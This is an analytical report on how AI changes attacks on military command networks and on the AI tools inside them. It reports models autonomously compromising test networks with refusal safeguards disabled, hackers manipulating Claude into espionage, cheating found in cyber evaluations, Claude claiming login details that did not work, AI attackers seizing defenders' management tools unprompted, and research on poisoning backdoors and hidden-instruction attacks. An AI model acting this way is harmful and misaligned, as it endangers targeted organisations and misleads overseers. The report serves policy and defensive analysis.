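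Some networks or parts of systems were off-limits to testers in some tests, so a system may pass without every way into it being tested. The Pentagon may also find fewer flaws in future because it has fewer people overseeing the tests. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), job cuts that began in May 2025 reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

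### How useful an attack would be in a war

Breaking into a system in a test is easier than disabling a rival's command system at the right moment in a war, and sceptics think people often confuse the two. The first obstacle is preparation. An attacker has to learn how unfamiliar equipment works and stay hidden until the attack. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral quoted by ThreatBeat, thinks the campaign behind the Caracas blackout probably took months. The New York Times reported that US officials considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences in 2011 but rejected it, partly because they had too little time to prepare.

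An attacker can also lose access when the defender installs an update, replaces a computer or changes a password for unrelated reasons. The attacker then has to start again, possibly just before the war they had been preparing for.

Even an attacker with access can't be sure what an attack will do. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a tradeoff between speed, intensity and control, so gaining in one usually means losing in another. The American tests support his point about control, since merely scanning some weapon systems caused parts of them to shut down, and one team had to stop for safety reasons. A spy who accidentally caused such a shutdown would have revealed the operation. The effects of a cyberattack are also harder to confirm than bomb damage, because a radar that has stopped transmitting may be broken, or its crew may have switched it off.

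These are good reasons to doubt that a state would rely on hacking alone to open a war. They may also explain why US forces brought jamming aircraft and bombs to Venezuela. But the objection about updates is weaker for military equipment than for an office computer. Officials from one programme told GAO they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only at certain locations. Attackers may therefore be able to use a flaw long after the military learns about it.

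Preparation time is also less of a problem for rivals who expect to confront each other for decades, because they can look for access in peacetime. AI tools that find flaws faster could shorten the work. Sutton reports that Chinese groups have remained in American infrastructure even after being discovered. The sceptics' case is strongest against a quick, precise and dependable knockout blow, and weaker against disruption that an attacker can prepare over years and combine with other weapons.

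### Working through an attack

Defenders increasingly assume that some intruders will get in. DOT&E wrote after its fiscal 2022 assessments that years of testing supported this assumption. The Pentagon's answer is "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking each user and device instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. This should make it harder for an intruder who steals one password to move to other machines. Stanton (2026), the general in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks, describes this work in *Statement for the Record*. He also wants the networks to send traffic around damaged links automatically, and says that key sites in some regions can already do so.

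Stanton is merging many separate networks into a single network for secret information, because one standard design is easier to understand and protect. This could help defenders, who now struggle to keep track of dozens of systems. But it conflicts with the principle of using different kinds of links, since a flaw in the standard design could affect everyone who uses it. The merger makes more sense for everyday military work than for nuclear orders, where keeping one unusual, older link may be worthwhile.

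As a last resort, forces can work by hand, using voice calls, paper maps, printed codes and orders that local commanders can follow if they lose contact. Manual methods are slower and cannot handle the amount of data that modern targeting depends on. They also require practice. In one test, operators needed outside help to restore a system after an attack. In 2011, America's top military officer ordered realistic exercises to show that forces could keep working through a cyberattack, including by switching to alternate methods. DOT&E later reported that such exercises had not become routine, and Route Fifty reported much the same in 2019.

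By 2023 many American commands were making their exercises more realistic, with the command responsible for the Pacific in the lead. DOT&E said it needed more testers who could imitate an advanced enemy. Without them, crews may practise switching to a backup radio that the simulated attacker has not attacked.

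## What AI adds to attacks on military networks, and to their defence

Attacks on command systems are hard largely because they take a lot of time and expertise, and AI could reduce the need for both. It could find flaws faster, combine minor flaws into a serious one, speed up each step of an attack, run many attempts at once, and let less skilled people do specialists' work. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and almost all of it comes from civilian or simulated networks.

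### Finding flaws and combining them

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the defence of the Pentagon's networks, told a conference in September 2026 that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* gives no starting date or source for the figure, so it is best treated as a senior official's estimate. The figure also doesn't separate flaws found by attackers from those found by defenders. Owners can repair flaws they find first, so a tenfold rise in discoveries would not mean that the danger had grown as much.

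Controlled tests also show that AI models are rapidly getting better at breaking into systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asks them to break into current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium tasks, compared with 15%. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Google's threat analysts of the first documented case of real attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

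Stanton said defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but attackers with AI can now chain flaws that seem insignificant. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of user accounts, another might expose an old file that contains a password, and a machine might still accept that password. Armed forces usually repair the most serious flaws first, which makes sense if minor ones are harmless by themselves. If AI makes it easy to search for combinations, a long list of unrepaired minor flaws becomes a much bigger problem.

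### The 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

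In May a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, chance alone would put the later version of Mythos Preview that far ahead of the earlier one nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good. But the later version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network and never reached the industrial part.

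Small improvements in reliability make a large difference over so many steps. If an attacker has to get all 32 right, with the same chance of success at each, 95% reliability gives

0.95³² = 0.19

or a 19% chance of finishing. With 99% reliability the chance is 72%. Applied to AISI's results, the same formula implies that reliability per step rose from about 96.3% to 98.4% between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The steps were not really equally hard, though. If they had been, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have completed about 18 steps on average, whereas Mythos Preview completed 22, so its failures tended to come later.

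Real attackers can usually try again after a failure, unless the failure gives them away. Suppose that each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and that each failed try has a probability q of alerting defenders who then end the attack. An attacker with unlimited time gets past a step with probability

p / (p + q(1 − p))

and the chance of getting past all 32 is as follows:

| Success rate per try (p) | Every failure ends the attack (q = 1) | Half of failures do (q = 0.5) | One in ten does (q = 0.1) |
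|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Under 0.1% | 2% | 45% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 97% |

The defender's alertness matters much more against a clumsy attacker than against a reliable one. But even a successful step can raise an alarm. If each step had a 3% chance of exposing the intruder, an attacker that never made a mistake would still complete all 32 steps only 38% of the time.

The network in AISI's test had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts, so only a model's own limits and its computing budget could stop it. The tests that GAO reviewed suggest that some American weapon systems were not much better defended.

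AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, so the estimates for the newest models are rough.

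### A better-protected network

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On December 1, 2026, it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is far better than 6 out of 10 on an easier network, but it doesn't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

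Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software that monitors for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route through it. The models were given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them and wrote their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

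Several conditions helped the models:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests.
- No person or AI system responded to alarms.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The computers lacked the most recent software updates.
- A router error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no login details.

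Because of the router error, Zero Energy provides little evidence about breaking in from outside, though it is still good evidence about what a model can do once it has a foothold. AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. AISI also reported in a July blog post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so how a model reached its goal matters as well as whether it did.

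Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that they also do not show that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

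### Speed, numbers and skill

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Speed helps an attacker finish before anyone reacts. It could also weaken one of the sceptics' main objections, that a routine update can destroy months of preparation just before a war. An update is less of a threat to an intruder who needs only hours to look for another way in, although AISI did not test this.

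Attempts are cheap enough to run many at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per successful run, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 such runs. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If one copy cannot find a way into a warning centre, a thousand copies might not find one either, and each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice. Running many copies is more useful against thousands of different targets, such as the suppliers, ports and phone companies a military depends on.

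The best evidence about skill comes from criminal cases and from companies that sell security. Trend Micro, a security company, found that one group compromised six Mexican government bodies in about nine days, starting on December 27, 2025, with an AI agent helping at every stage from the break-in onwards. In August the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a live network. All but one got in without human help, but only one carried out a complete attack (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). Neither case measures how much AI adds to a person's skill, which would require comparing similar attackers with and without it. AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure this either.

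AI may also help one attacker pass for another. Balassone and colleagues told AI agents to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. In the agents' successful attacks, 55–80% of the techniques matched the public profile of the group they were imitating. Some overlap was to be expected, because the agents' instructions came from those profiles. An investigator who relied mainly on technique could still blame the wrong country, though investigators also use other evidence, such as who rented a server, which an agent can't fake just by copying a style of attack.

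### How states have used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had manipulated its model Claude into trying to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and called it the first documented case of largely autonomous cyber espionage, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). The hackers got into "a small number" of the targets, and Anthropic estimated that AI agents had done 80–90% of the work, according to CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*.

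Anthropic could read the hackers' conversations with Claude, so it is a good source on what they asked the model to do. Outsiders can't check the estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that share is a poor measure of Claude's importance, since people still supervised the campaign. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the hackers couldn't rely on its results without checking them.

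In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an operation that appears to have needed less supervision. Over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents worked together against a government in Asia. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents took over 85 government accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records and reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The agents changed tactics when they ran into an obstacle. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the hackers built their system entirely from publicly available AI agents.

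SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack. China's role is less certain. The Financial Times described the hackers as suspected Chinese, and Dream recovered documents in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The language suggests a Chinese origin, but attackers could fairly easily plant it. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Dream did not name a group and Taiwan did not publicly blame a state. Dream sells AI security to governments and gains from alarming them, but the ministry's confirmation shows that it did not invent the attack.

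In these campaigns, AI may have changed how much labour spying takes more than how often it succeeds. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out that state hackers already had the advantage without AI and that China had kept access to American infrastructure for years. A government that could already break into a ministry with twenty specialists gains most from AI if the technology frees those specialists to attack harder targets.

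As of early December 2026, no AI-run attack on a military command system appears to have been publicly confirmed. The known victims of AI-run campaigns are civilian. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because both the attacker and the victim would have strong reasons to keep one secret. Public knowledge of AI's effect on military networks therefore comes mostly from tests and from comparison with civilian networks.

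### Booz Allen's simulated factory

Military bases rely on industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, generators and other machinery. Booz Allen says that frontier models met all eight attack goals it set them in a simulated factory at its laboratory in Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a network of hundreds of devices in protected layers, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The models received only the boundaries of the network. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it, after the required pause for human approval.

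A model also found a server with open connections to 14 devices, so access to that server gave access to all of them. It found that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show something else. An attacker who did the same at a military fuel depot could empty a tank while its gauge still read full.

These claims come from Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government and in its August report urges the government to speed up its use of AI for both attack and defence. The company designed the factory, chose the goals and decided what counted as success. The models met every goal, but this doesn't show how often they failed along the way. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, so the tests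 are weaker evidence about a site that has changed its passwords and restricts who can send commands.

The security company Dragos reached a similar conclusion from a real intrusion in Mexico. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore several government organisations' networks and pick out a system that might lead to a water utility's controls. Dragos found no new method of attack and no evidence that the intruder reached the controls, but it thought AI had cut the time and expertise needed to find the target. Both cases are evidence that AI saves time, a more modest claim than Booz Allen's perfect score suggests.

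### From a test range to a military network

Military networks, unlike most test ranges, have people watching for intruders, at least in principle. Balassone and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, tested AI attackers against AI defenders on two simulated networks, one corporate and one military. The attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The defenders had 30 minutes before each attack to change passwords and tighten settings. The attackers compromised the company network in all 10 experiments, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time, but failed in all 10 experiments on the military network.

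The military result is weaker than it looks, because the attackers may not have had enough time to succeed even without opposition. Each attack lasted about five and a half hours. In an earlier test, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade network with no defenders, compared with 4 hours for a company network. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had no new approaches left and were repeating the same scans. GPT-6.2 Astra might not get stuck in the same way. The experiments do support the narrower point that a network's layout can slow an AI attacker considerably.

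The defenders' software also gave the attackers an opening. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company network, the attackers took over the tool that the defenders used to manage their machines and sent commands through it, without being told to. A tool that lets defenders reach every computer quickly gives the same reach to an intruder who takes it over, so a military that adds security software without protecting it can make its network less safe.

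Unfamiliar equipment is another obstacle for an AI attacker. Models are trained mostly on public text, which contains a great deal about Windows but very little about how a particular missile-warning computer formats its messages. By contrast, industrial equipment like the real devices in Booz Allen's factory is on sale and often has public manuals. A state could reduce this problem by giving its model stolen documents or letting it practise on captured equipment. Otherwise, the model would have to experiment on the live system, where even a scan can cause a shutdown that reveals the intruder.

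Separation from the internet would limit an AI agent more than it limited Stuxnet. A frontier model runs on powerful computers, usually in a data centre, and the agent needs a link to them to receive its next instruction. On an isolated network, the attacker would have to install a much smaller model or decide every step in advance. AI could still help write such an attack, but it couldn't adapt the attack along the way, and adapting was what the models in Zero Energy did most impressively.

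In some ways, military networks are easier targets than AISI's simulation. Zero Energy contained no old equipment, whereas Stanton said the Pentagon had "postponed and deferred" the maintenance of its systems over three decades. He argued that it had failed to treat its network as a weapon that must be ready for use, like a tank or ship. Zero Energy's network was also entirely on-premises, which AISI notes is now rare among companies. Secret military networks are more likely to be set up this way, so this difference is less of a reason to discount the result for armed forces.

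AI probably threatens a military's everyday networks well before it threatens nuclear launch orders. Planning, supply and personnel systems run much of the same software as companies, and an attacker could delay an army by damaging them. The links that carry launch orders use rarer equipment, and a false order would still have to pass the crews' checks.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Defenders can often use a new model first. Developers limit access to their most capable systems, and the public versions of the Astra models include safeguards that AISI had to disable. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for errors in its own cloud systems. Owners also know their networks better than an intruder does, can give a model the source code, and can search every machine without having to hide.

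This head start is short. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. A state with a strong AI industry might have such a model sooner, and the hackers in Anthropic's case did not need an open model because they tricked a closed one into helping them.

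Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly the defender can make repairs. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days. A company might manage that for its office computers, but repairs to weapons can take months. A flaw that defenders find on the day a model comes out could therefore still be unfixed when attackers get a similar model.

Stanton has described the same problem across the Pentagon. At the TechNet Cyber conference, he talked about finding a flaw, writing a repair and distributing it throughout the department's network at speed. "We cannot do that," he said of his own organisation, and asked industry for help, according to AFCEA's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting*. AI can also write repairs faster, but writing them is only part of the delay. Somebody still has to check that a repair won't stop a radar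 from working, and then install it on a ship at sea.

Haigh also recommends taking systems offline if their owners cannot scan, repair or monitor them. That is sensible for a company's old web server, but a military can't do the same with an ageing early-warning radar, because switching it off would have the same effect as an attack that disabled it. The military can instead put newer equipment between the radar and the rest of the network to filter incoming traffic, which leaves the old flaws in place but makes them harder to reach.

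Defensive AI agents could react as fast as an AI intruder. In April 2026 the US Army ran an exercise with more than a dozen technology companies to decide how to use such agents. It planned to field and test two possible tools afterwards. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said the threat he had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. He thought that AI that only assisted people would leave the Army further behind.

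Stanton is more cautious, because a defender's mistakes harm its own side. He gave the example of an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on the network. An agent that changed a setting in a way its operators did not understand might cut him off, which Stanton called "an unacceptable risk". An attacker does not have this worry and may welcome accidental damage. Stanton suggested trying changes on a digital copy of the network first, which would make agents safer but slower.

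Many break-ins exploit familiar weaknesses rather than new flaws. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that, among large organisations in the NCSC's 2026 annual report, 88% of incidents began with exposed applications, deceptive messages, misused accounts or remote-access services. Defenders know how to protect against these, and better passwords and fewer exposed systems work against both people and AI agents. But the same weaknesses have persisted for decades, and AI makes it easier for attackers to look for organisations that have not fixed them.

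In the long run, AI could favour defence in new software, because developers can use AI to find and repair flaws before release. Armed forces keep equipment for decades, so that benefit will reach them late. For the next several years, attackers are more likely to gain on systems that take months to repair, and defenders on standard networks that they can update within hours. A command system usually contains both kinds, and an intruder can choose which to attack.

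## AI inside command systems as a new target

An attacker can use AI to break into a command system, but can also attack the AI that the system relies on, so that a trusted tool gives wrong answers. Suppose scouts report 400 enemy tanks near a border, and an attacker wants the commander to think there are only 40. An ordinary intruder would have to alter the reports, but someone who can mislead the AI that summarises them can leave them unchanged, so checking the reports for tampering would find nothing.

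An attack on the AI inside a command system doesn't always require breaking into the system, because armed forces feed their AI tools pictures, radio signals and documents from the outside world, and the enemy produces some of this material.

### What the United States is installing

In early May 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), announced a joint task force on running frontier models on the most secret military and intelligence networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three unnamed people, says the task force will assess how to run them safely. The NSA's AI Security Center will provide most of the technical expertise. The immediate reason was the arrival of models that can find software flaws faster than the best human hackers.

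The NSA has not disclosed which models it uses. Defense One (2026) notes that "access" to a model could mean using it through a company's service, running a copy on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. A company that hosts a model can fix it quickly, but can also change its behaviour without users noticing. A copy on a government network stays the same until someone updates it or tampers with it.

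The US Army is putting AI closer to the fighting. Its Next Generation Command and Control platform combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The Army has requested $4 billion for fiscal 2027 to keep testing and building it. In a desert exercise, soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces and vehicles in real time. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

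The Army scans the code of every application before admitting it and continues scanning afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This was a better result than in many of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, where operators missed the intruders. But a code scan can't show what an AI model has learned, because the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

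The American nuclear command system already uses older, simpler AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile-warning software that follows fixed rules to identify a launch and its path, then passes the result to people for checking. At NORAD, a tool called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

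By contrast, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. Shanahan is a retired US general who led Maven in its early years. The disagreement is probably mostly about what counts as AI. Engineers can trace a mistake in software with fixed rules because it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Tracing a mistake is much harder with the large models behind today's chatbots.

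US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, wants to use more AI. In March 2025 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", under human authority. As Mishra and Reiner point out, the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not mentioned AI directly. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said the nation that first fully and responsibly harnesses AI will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said that AI would not replace people in key decisions.

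Adding AI to command systems will probably take years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who noted that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI. They saw this delay as a chance to set rules before AI is added.

### What is known about China and Russia

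China has published little about how its nuclear command system is organised, and even less about the AI it contains. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), therefore relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports. Contracts offer some clues about China's other military networks. In 2020 a military unit reportedly bought a platform that uses AI to detect cyber threats. Another ordered software for processing text in several languages, and the ground forces signed a contract with a company that sells automated decision-making tools.

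It is unclear whether anyone uses these tools, but they would have the same weaknesses as American ones. One Chinese expert whom Saalman cites fears that in an emergency people would doubt the decisions of an opaque nuclear control system. An attacker could also exploit that doubt by making a reliable tool look unreliable.

Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, built to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of nuclear command, but it dates from the 1980s and is weak evidence of how Russia uses modern AI. According to The News (2026), SIPRI's latest yearbook says that AI in the nuclear command systems of all nine nuclear-armed states, Russia included, is thought to be confined to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, though this is a general judgement about nine secretive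 governments. The more concrete evidence on Russian military AI comes from captured drones, but it doesn't show what software Russian command posts use.

### Four weaknesses of AI components

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that AI gives attackers new ways to interfere with nuclear command, such as corrupted training data, tampered code, misleading inputs and hidden instructions. Research on civilian AI gives some idea of how serious these weaknesses are.

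An AI model learns from examples, so someone who can add false examples to its training data can teach it unwanted behavior. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to do this in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. A huge training set may therefore give less protection than it seems to. The documents only taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. Teaching a model to misjudge one country's troop movements might be harder.

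An enemy can also mislead a model without tampering with it, by showing it something designed to fool it, much as camouflage fools people. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) studied programs that play Go better than any human but lose to opponents trained to find their weaknesses. The researchers tried three defences, and newly trained opponents beat all of them. A model that recognises almost every ordinary aircraft could similarly fail on the few that an enemy has prepared to mislead it. But the opponents in this study could train against the programs without limit, which an enemy usually can't do against a secret military model.

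Language models receive both their orders and the documents they read as text, so a model may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and other ways of manipulating models. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported almost no successful attacks. Keeping a network off the internet doesn't remove this danger, since intelligence staff bring in captured files and intercepted messages. It does make attacks harder, because an attacker who can't see the model's answers can't tell which attempts worked.

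A supplier, or someone who has infiltrated one, could change a model before delivery. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of its tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political rules, and did not claim that they were sabotage. A buyer may not be able to tell the two apart.

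Cyber Command may face this problem directly. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that it intends to use the strongest models whatever their country of origin, and that its chief AI officer said operators might want "an open-source made-in-China model". The command is building infrastructure to switch between models, which would help if one supplier turned out to be compromised but also means vetting more suppliers. Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* reports that General Caine has raised similar concerns about the Pentagon's dependence on private software not designed for military use.

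### How a wrong summary misleads a human decision-maker

A wrong summary can do harm even if a person makes every decision. An officer with 500 reports and ten minutes cannot read them all, which is why the military wants AI to summarise them. If the summary leaves out the one report that identifies a missile launch as a scheduled test, the officer may mistake the launch for an attack and have no reason to question that conclusion.

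People also tend to trust machines too much, a habit called automation bias. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop cited research in which people followed a machine's directions despite obvious reasons not to. Because of this bias, a more accurate tool can lead to more uncaught mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a mistake in one case out of 100, and careful staff catch nine out of ten mistakes, so one case in 1,000 has an uncaught mistake. If an improved tool makes a mistake in one case out of 300, but the staff relax and catch only half of them, one case in 600 has an uncaught mistake.

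Shanahan's main worry is that AI outside the nuclear command system could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing. An image-recognition tool might mislabel a vehicle, an analyst might use the label in a report, and a language model might summarise that report for a general. By then, a guess can look like a fact. Several reports may also seem to confirm each other when they all depend on the same mistake.

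This could weaken the practice of checking one sensor against another. Suppose two sensors each independently give a false alarm in 1% of cases. Both will be wrong in one case out of 10,000. If a single AI tool interprets both, and makes an error that turns both readings into false alarms once in 1,000 cases, a joint false alarm becomes about 11 times as likely. According to the US think tank CNAS (2025), one of the main factors that determine nuclear risk is the extent to which AI becomes a single point of failure.

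NORAD's sensor data used to sit in separate systems, so no one could see all of it together. By merging the data, Pathfinder may reveal a threat that each sensor alone would miss. NORAD should probably also keep direct access to the sensors, like the access that let officers dismiss the false attack warning of 1979.

### Testing time and the cost of delay

All four weaknesses are more dangerous if rivalry leaves less time for testing. Testers working under Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models would have to start again with each one, because it may fail differently from the model it replaces. Chinese scholars similarly warned in a 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised by Saalman, that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI.

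Governments that face the same rival can still make different choices about how much to test AI. Perry World House (2026), an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that competition with China influenced both the Biden and Trump administrations. But Biden ordered federal agencies in 2023 to test AI rigorously, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025, calling it a barrier to American leadership.

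Officials reply that slow adoption is dangerous too. Sutton told Congress in April 2026 that the United States must adopt frontier AI "at speed" because hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already use AI. She also called for protecting the models. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, argued that the advantage goes to whichever side can keep building, deploying and updating its models quickly. He also wants the systems to keep working under attack.

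AI may also detect intruders whom people miss. Rudd says that Cyber Command is investing in it for this purpose and that some of its AI pilot projects already affect operations, but he gives no figures. The idea is plausible, given that GAO found operators ignoring an alarm that was always red. How much AI helps depends largely on how often it flags harmless activity. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them caused by an intruder. A tool that catches 99% of hostile events but also flags one harmless event in 1,000 would raise about 1,010 alarms, only ten of them real. If it flagged one harmless event in 10,000, it would raise about 110 alarms, which a small team could check.

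The case for speed is strongest for AI that searches networks and code, because staff can check most of its findings before acting. It is weaker for AI that advises commanders in a crisis. Correll expects AI to notice signs of change long before a human analyst could, which would give leaders more warning. But workshop participants pointed out that governments can gain time in other ways, such as changing their nuclear doctrine, and that rapid AI analysis might push leaders to decide sooner.

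### Proposed tests and limits

At the February 2025 workshop, participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in the nuclear command system. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes three kinds of test. Testers would use realistic and possibly secret data to measure how often a model invents facts. They would observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the model and its operators as an enemy might.

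The tests with operators matter most for misplaced trust, because a model's accuracy in a laboratory doesn't show whether an exhausted officer will notice its mistakes. Accuracy is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a tool errs less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases in a row without an error. No one has data from a real nuclear attack, so testers would have to simulate many of these cases. Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of cases they had thought of, and an enemy would look for others.

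The workshop report also recommends comparing AI with simpler alternatives before installing it, and keeping it out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It suggests training people to think critically about AI's advice when they are under stress. Shanahan would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, but staff may not know that a model wrote some of the text they use, because it may have passed through several reports before reaching them. Labels that stay attached to such text would make his rule easier to follow.

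Other proposals would limit the damage from an AI component that fails. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests automated "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials, and independent audits. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wants developers to give outsiders access for testing and to build systems that people can monitor and halt. Halting a tool in a crisis is safe only if the staff can still do the work without it, which is a good reason to keep manual backups like the soldiers' whiteboard maps.

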